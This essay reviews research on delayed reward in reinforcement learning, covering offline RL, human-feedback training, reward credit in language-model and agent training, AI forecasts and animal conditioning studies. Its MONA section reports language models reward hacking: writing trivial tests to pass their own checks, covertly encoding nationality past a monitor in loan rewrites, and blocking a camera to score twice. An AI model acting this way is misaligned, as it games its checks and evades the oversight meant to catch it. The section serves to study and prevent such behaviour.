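In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains only on recorded states, actions and outcomes, so it does not need to search for rewards. Delay can still slow it down, because it has to pass information about rewards back through many earlier states. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, with far more data than researchers normally use.

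The first experiment used a combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two actions moved the learner forward and the other sent it back to the start. Each step carried a penalty of 1 until the lock opened. The recorded data covered the whole lock evenly and nothing was random, so any difficulty had to come from learning the values, not from searching or noise.

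They compared ordinary DQN, whose target contains one reward and the estimate for the next state, with a version whose target contains 64 rewards and the estimate for the state after them. In the longest lock, information has to pass back 4,096 times with the first method but 64 times with the second. As the lock grew longer, the performance of ordinary DQN fell faster than that of the 64-step version. Its estimates fitted their targets about as well as the 64-step version's did, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Small errors in each target had accumulated along the way. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all.

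The lock's reward horizon was the same for both methods, since they learned from the same rewards. Laud shortens the delay by changing the rewards, whereas the 64-step target changes how far a learner carries them in a single update. (The 64-step learner did have data suited to it, in which each recorded stretch contained either 64 correct actions or 64 wrong ones. Ordinary DQN did worse on that data than on its own.)

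The main experiments used four difficult tasks for simulated robots. In two, a robot arm had to solve a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons. In the third, it had to arrange eight cubes, and in the fourth a humanoid had to walk through a large maze. The researchers trained each method on data sets of between one million and one billion recorded steps. The largest data set was 1,000 times the usual size.

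They distinguished two kinds of horizon. The value horizon is the number of updates needed to carry information back from the goal. The policy horizon concerns how hard it is to choose the next action toward a distant goal, even if the values are correct. Multi-step targets shorten the value horizon, and subgoals shorten the policy horizon by having one part of the program choose a nearby state to aim for and another choose the actions to get there.

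Their own method, SHARSA, does both. It proposes 32 subgoals, each 25 or 50 steps ahead depending on the task, and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. It then imitates the recorded actions that led to similar states. A variant, double SHARSA, also uses estimated values to choose individual actions. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts after training on one billion recorded steps for the first three tasks and 100 million for the maze.

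| Method | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Eight cubes | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step value learning (SAC+BC) | 16 | 16 | 0 | 36 |
| The same with 25- or 50-step targets | 71 | 36 | 0 | 91 |
| Imitation alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Imitation with subgoals | 5 | 4 | 27 | 27 |
| SHARSA | 96 | 71 | 21 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 98 | 72 | 16 | 68 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that a long value horizon can hold back learning, because the methods differ only in the length of the target. Lengthening the target from one step to many raised success from 16% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze. Park and colleagues also tried nine other changes to the standard methods, including a network about 35 times as large and training for five times as long, but none helped as much overall.

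In the cube experiments, imitation with subgoals succeeded in 27% of attempts, while imitation alone and multi-step targets never succeeded. Imitation with subgoals uses no rewards, so the gain cannot have come from earlier feedback about rewards. It came instead from breaking the task into shorter pieces, which made the actions easier to learn. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to a shorter horizon may therefore have nothing to do with delayed reward.

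Multi-step targets did not help when there was little data. With one million recorded steps, one-step learning solved 17% of attempts at the smaller puzzle and 9% at the larger one, while the multi-step version failed every attempt at both. More data did not always help a method with a short horizon. SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data set grew from 100 million to one billion steps. No method came close to solving all four tasks.

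Multi-step targets and SHARSA also rely on the recorded actions being close to optimal over short stretches. Suppose action A earns 1 if the right action follows and 0 otherwise, while action B always earns 0.2. If only a tenth of the recorded attempts at A continue correctly, a two-step target values A at 0.1 and the learner chooses B. One-step Q-learning can combine A with the right second action, so it values A at 1. More data of the same kind would not correct the two-step learner's error.

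*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such failures can be fundamental, because shortening the horizon can destroy information the learner needs to identify the best policy, or can give the learner the wrong objective. The paper acknowledges that horizon reduction has worked well in experiments and calls for research into which tasks and data sets it is safe for.

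### Learners with several discount horizons

A learner can also deal with delay by choosing how far ahead to look. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, began by measuring which discount horizon worked best on a set of small grids. In one task, the learner had to collect 40 rewards arranged in two clusters. After training, a horizon of about 16 steps worked best when the clusters were compact, and one of about 32 steps worked best when the rewards were more widely scattered. Having fewer rewards also favoured a longer horizon.

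The best setting varied even more between tasks. Horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best for collecting scattered rewards, while anything from 32 to 512 worked well for reaching a single goal past patches of lava. In a four-room task with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit, 128 was best. These results fit the idea that the required look-ahead depends on where the rewards are. But they measure the quality of the final policy rather than the speed of learning, and a discount horizon can be best for reasons unrelated to the reward horizon.

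The researchers then built a learner that kept a separate Q-value table for each of several discount factors and learned how much weight to give each table in each state. It trained on the three tasks one after another, for 4,000 episodes each. Over ten runs with different random seeds, its total reward per episode stayed between 36 and 40, close to that of the best learner with a single discount factor. In the four-room task, it learned to collect the large prize in every run but was less reliable at collecting the small rewards afterwards. In about half the runs, it also gave the most weight in that task to discount factors that did poorly on their own. Samiei and colleagues suggest testing more seeds and comparing the method with other ways of adapting the discount factor.

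## Evidence from human trainers and from language-model training

A judge who can foresee where an action leads can reward it immediately, so the learner needs to look only one step ahead. A person who knows the task might therefore supply a rough version of Laud's opportunity value by approving or disapproving of the learner's moves.

### Agents trained by people

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied programs whose only feedback came from a human trainer. The trainer watched the program act and pressed one key to reward it (1) or another to punish it (−1). The program learned to predict these rewards from the state and the action, and used the predictions to plan.

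Earlier researchers in this field had discounted later rewards unusually heavily. γ is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but researchers using human trainers usually set it between 0.7 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone set it to 0 in their own earlier system. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

Knox and Stone attribute the need for heavy discounting to trainers' tendency to give more positive reward than negative. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 people did so, including eight who were teaching Tetris to programs that could not clear even ten lines a game.

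Generous reward does no harm if the learner considers only the next reward. But a far-sighted learner may find that it can collect more reward by going round in circles than by reaching the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode. Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit. If γ is 1, repeating the loop forever gives infinite total reward, which exceeds any finite reward at the goal. If γ is 0.99, a loop that gives an average reward of 0.5 per step is still worth about 50.

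Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives 1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left, and episodes have no time limit. A learner with γ at 0 always goes right. From the last cell, finishing earns 1, while pacing back and forth for ever is worth (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²). This exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.82, and at 0.99 it is about 24.6. The trainer's feedback ranks the two moves correctly after one step, so its reward horizon is 1, but a learner that adds up more of it gets the wrong answer. (Undiscounted potential-based rewards would avoid this, because they cancel out around any loop.)

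Knox and Stone first tested the idea with recorded rewards from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley. They trained new learners on these rewards with different discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 sets of rewards led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The learners with γ = 1 never reached the goal, even though they collected more predicted reward than those with γ = 0. But the trainers had taught a short-sighted program, and they might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

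In a second experiment, the trainers therefore worked with the same discount factor that was under test. Each of 42 people trained a program to cross a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Success became less common as γ rose from 0 to 1. The difference between the two extremes was significant (p = 0.0006), but with only seven to ten people per setting, the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not (p = 0.44). The rewards from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward, perhaps because they saw that rewarding the program was not working.

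This is good evidence that a short look-ahead can suit human feedback, but weak evidence that delay slows learning. The program updated its values for the whole grid about 40 times per step, so information passed back through the states with little delay. It failed at high discount factors because it succeeded in maximising the wrong total.

The remedy was to make the task continuous, an idea Knox and Stone had raised in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, their earlier paper on the first two experiments. When the program reached the goal, it now went back to the start and could keep earning rewards. Among 107 new trainers, success was about equally common at every discount factor below 1.

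Far-sighted programs also learned more. Knox and Stone blocked the usual route of programs that had reached the goal five times. With γ at 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way to the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. A program that looks one step ahead learns which moves the trainer approves of, which helps little when those moves stop working. Looking further ahead lets it learn something about where the trainer wants it to go.

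### People who compare fragments of behaviour

Many later systems learn from comparisons. A person chooses the better of two short fragments of behaviour, and the program infers a reward function that would explain the choices. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues popularised a simple model of these choices. This model assumes that people add up the rewards within each fragment and ignore whatever would happen next.

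Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, doubt that people judge a short stretch of behavior only by the rewards within it. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step earns a reward of −1. One step in the wrong direction totals −1 and two steps in the right direction total −2, so a model that only adds up these rewards predicts that the person will prefer the wrong direction. In chess, a person's opinion of a few moves surely depends on who seems likely to win afterwards. The experiments by Christiano and colleagues also support this doubt, since the reward functions they learned from comparisons included rewards that people expected later. People probably do count later effects, although Marklund and Van Roy support this mainly with examples and mathematics, not with new experiments on people.

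They compare two models that allow for foresight. The first, which Knox and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds up the advantage of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s). This is close to Laud's opportunity value. The second adds up the rewards in the fragment and then adds the person's estimate of how much reward will follow:

r(s_0, a_0) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

If the person's estimates are correct and nothing is random, both models rank fragments with the same starting point in the same order. The models differ when the person is mistaken. If someone wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, they will approve of moves to the left. Under the first model, a program given the grid's actual rules will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge. Under the second, it can attribute the preference to a mistaken V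 and still learn that the person wants the treasure.

A judge's foresight therefore shortens the reward horizon only to the extent that the judge's beliefs are correct. A learner that simply follows a mistaken judge can quickly learn the wrong behaviour, as Laud's walking machine did when Laud guessed the wrong gait.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and reinforcement learning can treat each token as an action. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, a 4,000-token solution provides one piece of feedback for 4,000 actions, and the first action may have a reward horizon of nearly 4,000 tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the model determines when its answer ends, so the delay also changes during training. Some developers penalize long answers to limit this delay.

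Treating the whole answer as a single action would instead make the reward horizon 1, but the problem would be no easier, because the learner would have to choose among an enormous number of actions.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, spreads the final reward evenly over the tokens. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets the score

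(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Every token in the answer receives this score. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn a reward of 1, each of their tokens gets a score of about 1.73, and each token in the other six gets −0.58. A pointless detour in a correct answer therefore gets as much credit as the decisive step. Training can distinguish the two only over many answers, if detours appear in wrong answers as often as in correct ones. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

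According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the variance of the final return can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A reward of 0 or 1 limits this growth, because its variance cannot exceed 0.25. The paper's other concern, which seems more serious, is that models in long exchanges with outside tools increasingly produce rare tokens, such as meaningless or repetitive text, and that these can cause disproportionately large updates to the policy.

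Researchers first tried rewarding individual steps. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that outcome and process rewards led to similar rates of wrong answers on school mathematics. Feedback on the steps mainly reduced faulty reasoning behind correct answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used about 800,000 human labels for individual steps to train a model that picks the best of many solutions. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on outcomes. This showed that step labels are informative, but the experiment did not measure how fast a model learns to solve problems when trained on them.

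*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then suggested that outcome rewards could be enough. DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for a correct final answer and the right format. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, while its answers grew to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek also tried process rewards, which score individual steps, but had trouble defining a step and judging whether it was correct. It warned that models learn to exploit a trained reward model.

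The starting score of 15.6% helps to explain this success, because it meant that about one attempt in six already earned a reward. A model choosing at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a given three-token sequence once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Most of the search for rewarded answers had already happened during pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token and gets feedback on every one.

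### When the first success is rare

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a pretrained model seldom succeeds. They linked school mathematics problems into chains, in which each answer supplied a number for the next problem, and rewarded only the last answer. Their main model had three billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy expected if mistakes on different problems were independent.

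| Problems in the chain | Expected if independent | Before training | After staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 9.8% |

In staged training, the model practised on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 training steps and 200 sample problems at each length. (The figure for chains of three comes from a model that had trained only up to that length.) Training only on single problems did not improve accuracy on longer chains. Neither did training only on chains of five, or even on a random mixture of all five lengths with the same amount of computation.

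If all questions are equally hard, a success rate of 3.6% means that only about a quarter of groups of eight answers contain a correct one. A method like GRPO learns nothing from the other groups. Staged training avoids this problem because training on chains of one length raises the success rate at the next. After training on chains of up to four, the model solved 9.2% of chains of five before training on any of them.

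Staged training did not shorten the delay before the reward on a chain of five compared with direct training. It mainly made the reward easier to find, which supports the view that the search for reward is the main reason long delays slow learning. Motwani and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that staged training reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. But even after staged training, the model got nine out of ten chains of five wrong.

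### Longer episodes for agents

A language model acting as an agent works in turns. It writes a response, which may include a command to a search engine or another tool, and reads the result before continuing. Researchers can vary the length of an episode by limiting the number of turns.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports training agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps per attempt. With 20 steps, noisy credit assignment slowed learning at first, and the agents recovered only after several rounds of training. They then did better than agents with lower limits on complex sites that needed exploration, but there was little difference on simpler sites. Agents with a low limit had fewer successful attempts to learn from.

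*Elastic Horizon* (2026) found a similar split with a fixed limit of 50 steps. This long limit helped on AppWorld, where tasks involve several apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions. A method that adjusted the limit during training did best on both, with models of 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Midway through training, it used 25% fewer tokens per training step than ordinary GRPO. At the end, it used 11% fewer than the alternative that used the most tokens. These reductions are useful but far smaller than the factors of thousands in the Horizon-Learn bound.

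*Long-MDR* (2026) describes a training schedule for agents that do research with text and images, which starts with a few tool calls and increases to 75 turns. Early in training, extra turns mostly prolonged attempts that would have failed anyway.

Limits like these also make some tasks impossible and change how much text the model produces per attempt. A direct test of Laud's claim would keep episodes the same length and give the useful feedback earlier.

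### Credit for each turn

Methods that give credit to individual turns come closer to such a test. *TRACE* (2026) notes that the final reward covers many decisions without identifying which turns made a correct answer more likely. It therefore assigns credit at each tool call, when the agent gains new information.

GiGPO, a method that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds similar states in different attempts at the same task and compares what followed. Suppose eight attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of search results. Five open the first item, and three of those succeed. The other three open the second item and fail. GiGPO then credits opening the first item. Feng and colleagues reported gains over GRPO of more than 12% on text-based household tasks and more than 9% in a simulated online shop, using the same number of attempts.

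But useful comparisons may be scarce at the points that matter most. *TreeHCA* (2026) therefore describes a method that starts extra continuations from chosen points in an attempt and scores each turn by how those continuations end. A good turn may also contain both useful and useless tokens, so *VETTA* (2026) estimates values for turns and tokens separately and combines them in one update.

Like RUDDER, all these methods help the learner make better use of a late reward, but the learner still has to wait for the outcome. Other methods use a judge to score a turn before anyone knows the outcome. In TARL, which *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes, the judge is another language model. In SWEET-RL, it is a critic with information that the acting model doesn't have. A judge can shorten the reward horizon to a single turn if its scores rank the possible turns correctly.

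The evidence for turn-level credit is encouraging but narrow. The method in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) brought consistent improvements, but mainly in models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that researchers judge most methods by how often the agent completes the whole task. A higher success rate doesn't show that the credit went to the right turns. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, no theory yet predicts how performance falls as tasks get longer.

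### A short horizon as a safety measure

The work discussed so far treats a long horizon as an obstacle to learning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon for a different reason, to keep a learner from finding strategies its designers do not want. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would object to. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps that work together, such as disabling a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have detected.

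Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains the learner to maximise

immediate reward + approval

for each action, with no credit for anything that happens later. The approval is an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. It therefore plays the part of an opportunity value, with the overseer's predictions in place of the true values. The learner can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

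Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better programs.

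In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in its wording, for instance by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged these rewrites. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

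The third was a grid where the learner should push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so a learner that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the original researchers' released data on a neural-network learner. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

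Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps the learner optimised over on this grid. The learner was more likely to block the camera at longer horizons. When they added noise to the approval, the learner needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it did well without cheating at some horizon. The right horizon here depended on how good the overseer's foresight was.

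The approval must also not depend on the action's actual outcome. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The learner soon began hinting at the nationality in ways that influenced the copy, and the reward hacking came back.

MONA lowers performance because a learner cannot discover good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. A learner trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

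The approval on the grid came from a known good policy, which a real overseer would not have. Heath replaced it with approval from a program trained on examples. His best version never hacked the reward but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it probably had not learned enough to do either. It is still unknown whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

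### Horizons in forecasts of AI progress

A related quantity was important in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), an influential forecast of how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Cotra defined the effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is possible to tell whether a small change has improved the model or made it worse. She measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the amount of data a model processes in the time a person would take to think for a second.

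Her estimate of the computation needed for training was proportional to this length. The shortest range she considered was 1 to 1,000 seconds, and the longest was 1 million to 1 billion seconds (about 12 days to 32 years). The estimate is a million times larger at the middle of the longest range than at the middle of the shortest. Unlike the reward horizon, her measure includes the extra data needed to average out noise, and it applies to changes to the whole model instead of single actions.

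The long ranges assumed that a model might have to learn long tasks from feedback delayed about as long as the tasks themselves. Cotra gave this possibility less weight in 2022. Training on short horizons had come to seem more plausible, which was part of why she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. R1-Zero fits that view because it learned most of what it knew from feedback on single tokens and needed late rewards only afterwards.

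Later forecasters have often started from the length of the tasks that models can already do. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which defines a model's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

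This measures what a trained model can do, but it doesn't show when the model received feedback in training. A model that completes a 16-hour task may have learned from rewards after every step, or from rewards at the end of much shorter tasks.

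## Animal experiments on delayed reward

In the conclusion of his thesis, Laud calls the reward horizon "not surprising when viewed in light of the conditioning process". His only psychological source on conditioning is a two-page encyclopaedia entry by Nicholas Mackintosh, and his bibliography lists no animal experiments, although psychologists had by then studied delayed reward in animals for more than seventy years. Their experiments support him by showing that delaying a reward usually slows learning, but the delay that animals can tolerate ranges from less than a second to several hours, depending on what they are learning and what happens during the delay.

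### What Laud takes from conditioning

Laud compares an animal's response to an action in reinforcement learning, and the reinforcer to a reward. Conditioning attaches a response to a situation, much as a policy assigns an action to each state. Laud argues that conditioning is less likely to succeed when the reinforcer is less immediately linked to individual actions, because the correlation between them is no longer apparent. Shaping restores the link by reinforcing each action separately.

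He also equates the reward horizon with the strength of the association between a behaviour and its consequences, but that association gets stronger as the animal learns, while the reward horizon is a property of the task and doesn't change with learning. A better counterpart is the delay of reinforcement, the time between a response and its reward, which the experimenter sets in advance.

The word "shaping" also means different things in the two fields. An animal trainer gradually raises the standard for earning the same reward, whereas in reward shaping the designer adds rewards to a task that stays the same. Laud's example is a trainer who feeds an animal for approaching a lever, instead of waiting for it to press the lever by accident. Once the animal reliably approaches, though, the trainer withholds the food until it touches the lever, and later until it presses.

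If the trainer never raised the standard, the animal would have no reason to press the lever, since approaching it would already bring food. Trainers avoid this by withdrawing the early rewards, and potential-based shaping avoids it by making the added rewards cancel out. Animal shaping is closer to the staged training in *h1*, where the chains of problems grew longer but the reward stayed the same. Animal shaping works partly by making the first reward easier to find, so its success is not clear evidence about the effect of delay.

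### The delay gradient

Early experiments on delay gave conflicting results, which Perin tried to reconcile in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient* (1943). Watson had found that animals learned to dig through a sawdust barrier just as easily when their food came 30 seconds late as when it came at once. Warden and Haas had found that even a five-minute delay did not slow maze learning. But Hamilton, and Wolfe in a 1934 study of rats, had found that animals learned a maze much less readily with a one-minute delay.

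Perin's explanation was that the animals had waited in different places. In the experiments by Watson and by Warden and Haas, they went straight into the feeding compartment, where a perforated lid kept them from the food. Hamilton and Wolfe made their animals wait outside. For the animals inside, the compartment and the food under the lid acted as conditioned reinforcers, which are stimuli that reward behaviour because the animal has learned to associate them with a reward.

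Perin trained groups of 25 rats with delays of 0, 2, 5 and 10 seconds before food, and a group of 16 with a delay of 30 seconds. He timed how long they took to respond on each trial. Even a two-second delay seemed to slow improvement, and after 50 trials the rats with that delay still took longer to respond than those fed at once. Psychologists call this decline in learning with longer delays the delay gradient.

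*Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients in SHR and WKY rats* describes the gradient with a formula:

influence = ce^(−λt) + b

Here t is the time between a response and the reward, and the influence is the probability that the response reappears in the next interval between rewards. The constant b is the influence that remains after a long delay, c is the extra influence of an immediate reward, and λ sets how quickly that extra influence fades. In one of the two strains of rat, the fitted probability for a response just before the reward was about 0.62.

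An exponential gradient could make the amount of experience needed for learning grow exponentially with the delay, as in the Horizon-Learn bound, but for a different reason. The growth would come from a fading link between the response and the reward, even if the animal had only one response to learn about. If the extra influence halves every five seconds, a reward that comes 30 seconds late has only 1/64 of the extra influence of an immediate one, so the animal might need 64 times as many rewards to learn as much.

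### Cues that bridge the delay

In 1948 Grice tried to remove every cue that could connect a choice with its delayed reward. His rats chose between a black and a white alley and then waited in a grey one, whichever colour they had chosen. The colours changed sides from trial to trial, so a rat could not use its position as a reminder. A delay of half a second was enough to slow learning. Rats with a five-second delay needed hundreds of trials, and most of those with a ten-second delay failed to learn at all. Other rats with a five-second delay learned much faster when Grice fed them in a compartment of the same colour as the correct alley.

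Barnes writes in *Place of Delay and Interference in Long Delay Learning* (1978) that psychologists long took such results as proof that learning requires an immediate reward, either food or a conditioned reinforcer.

A conditioned reinforcer works much like one of Laud's subgoals, because both give an early sign of progress in place of a late reward. But an animal learns a cue's value for itself, by experiencing the cue together with food, much as a temporal-difference learner would.

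Yet the coloured compartment did not shorten the reward horizon as Laud defines it. He counts only rewards, and Grice's rats got their food after the same five seconds with or without the matching colour. The colour changed what the rats could observe, which is also how the two combination locks discussed earlier differed. These experiments support the use of subgoals, and they also show that two tasks with the same reward horizon can differ greatly in difficulty.

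The psychologist Sam Revusky pointed out that a bridging cue only has to appear just after the response and again just before the outcome. Barnes cites an experiment by Bixenstine (1956) in which a blinking light, shown as rats approached a food trough, meant that eating would bring a delayed electric shock. For the experimental groups, the light also blinked during the three seconds before the shock. All of these groups learned to eat less when they saw the light, although it was off for most of the delay.

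Temporal-difference learning can explain this simply. If the learner treats both appearances of the light as the same state, whatever it learns about the light just before the shock carries over immediately to the light at the trough, without having to pass back through every moment in between.

### Lever pressing without a signal

Later experiments showed that animals can learn over much longer delays than Grice's rats did, even when nothing obvious bridged the delay. *Response Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement* (Lattal and Gleeson, 1990) found that rats learned to press a lever and pigeons learned to peck a key when food came up to 30 seconds later. The animals had no previous training in the response, the experimenters did not shape it, and no signal marked the delay.

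In *Free-operant Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement*, Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths (1992) gave hungry rats food up to 64 seconds after they pressed a lever. They compared the group at each delay with control rats that received food regardless of whether they pressed. Rats learned to press at delays of up to 32 seconds, but at 64 seconds they pressed no more than the controls.

The results may differ from Grice's partly because these rats had an easier problem. They only had to discover that pressing was worthwhile, whereas Grice's rats had to remember which of two colours they had entered. Another possible reason is that a rat in a chamber can go on pressing during the delay. In the experiment by Dickinson and colleagues, each press could bring food after the set delay, whatever the rat did next (though only the first press in any second counted). If a rat presses once every ten seconds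 and the delay is 32 seconds, each delivery of food comes two seconds after the latest press. A rat that credits that press still learns to press, even though an earlier press caused the food.

To rule out accidental short delays between response and reward, experimenters can use a resetting delay, in which every new response restarts the delay. In 1993 Critchfield and Lattal used a resetting delay of 30 seconds and replaced the lever with a light beam near the ceiling, so that the rats couldn't rely on the feel or click of a lever as immediate feedback. Every rat learned to break the beam, with or without a tone straight after the response, so neither an immediate cue nor an accidental short delay was necessary for learning.

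But a resetting delay also changes the best policy. If the delay is 30 seconds, a rat that responds every ten seconds never gets food, and the quickest way to earn it is to respond once and then wait. A perfect learner would therefore respond less than twice a minute. A low response rate may mean that the rat has learned the rule well, so it is a poor measure of how much the delay slowed learning. This change in the best policy could help explain why, in an experiment by Wilkenfield and colleagues (1992), rats with resetting delays of 16 or 32 seconds pressed a dummy lever, which did not postpone the food, more often than the working one.

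Even without this complication, delay slows learning. In *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement in the rat*, Cardinal and Cheung (2005) gave rats one lever that delivered food and one that did nothing. Rats with no brain damage took longer to learn when the food was delayed, but they still learned to tell the two levers apart.

Earlier training with immediate reward can reduce the effect of a delay. Costa and Boakes (2007), in *Maintenance of responding when reinforcement becomes delayed*, trained some rats with immediate food before introducing a delay of 20 seconds, and these rats went on pressing. Other rats had the same delay from the start and pressed little throughout. This result, like the staged training of language models, suggests that a long delay does most harm before the learner has found a rewarding response. A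 rat that has already learned to press will keep earning food, so it has more chances to learn about the delay.

### Rival causes and where the animal waits

Dickinson and colleagues found a way to help rats learn even when food came 64 seconds after the lever press. Before each session, they put the rats in the chamber for a while without the lever. These rats then pressed more than the control rats. The delay, the food and the lever were the same as before, so the reward horizon had not changed.

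A likely explanation is that the chamber competes with the lever as a cause of the food. The rat is in the chamber when the food arrives, but it pressed the lever some time earlier. If the rat has spent time in the chamber without food, the chamber becomes a less plausible cause. Dickinson, Watt and Varga tested this with a 32-second delay in *Context Conditioning and Free-operant Acquisition under Delayed Reinforcement*. Time in the chamber without the lever again helped the rats to learn, but it helped less if they got free food there.

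Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning about places, may also reduce this competition. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice in rats*, Cheung and Cardinal (2005) found that delay slowed learning less in rats with this damage. Perhaps these rats learned less about the chamber and so were less likely to attribute the food to it. They were not simply better learners, because they responded less than normal rats when there was no delay. With a 20-second delay they responded slightly more than normal rats, but that difference was not statistically significant on its own.

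In 1971, Revusky built a general theory around competition between causes. As the time between two events grows, more events occur between them, and any of these may become associated with either the first event or the second. According to the theory, these associations interfere with learning the true connection, and the delay itself does little harm. An experimenter should therefore be able to lengthen the delay without spoiling learning, as long as the animal doesn't connect the intervening events with the task.

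Bow Tong Lett tested this idea with rats that had to learn which side of a T-maze led to food. She noticed that rats could connect events many minutes apart if they spent the time between them outside the apparatus. In one of Revusky's experiments, the colour of the goal box at the end of one run signalled whether the next run would bring food, and rats learned this with at least four minutes between runs. Lett therefore took each rat out of the maze as soon as it had chosen a side and put it in its home cage for the delay. She then returned it to the start of the maze, where it got food if its choice had been correct. Rats learned with delays of one to eight minutes, and in a later experiment with a delay of an hour.

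The table shows the results when Barnes and Lett changed where rats spent the delay. Barnes compared three places, using a one-minute delay, and Lett kept rats in the chosen alley for part of a two-minute delay.

| Total delay | Where the rat waited | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Start box of the maze | None |
| 1 minute | Separate box resembling the start box | Intermediate |
| 1 minute | Home cage | Successful |
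| 2 minutes | Chosen alley for 60 seconds, then home cage | Poorest of Lett's groups |
| 2 minutes | Chosen alley for 15 seconds, then home cage | Intermediate |
| 2 minutes | Home cage throughout | Best of Lett's groups |

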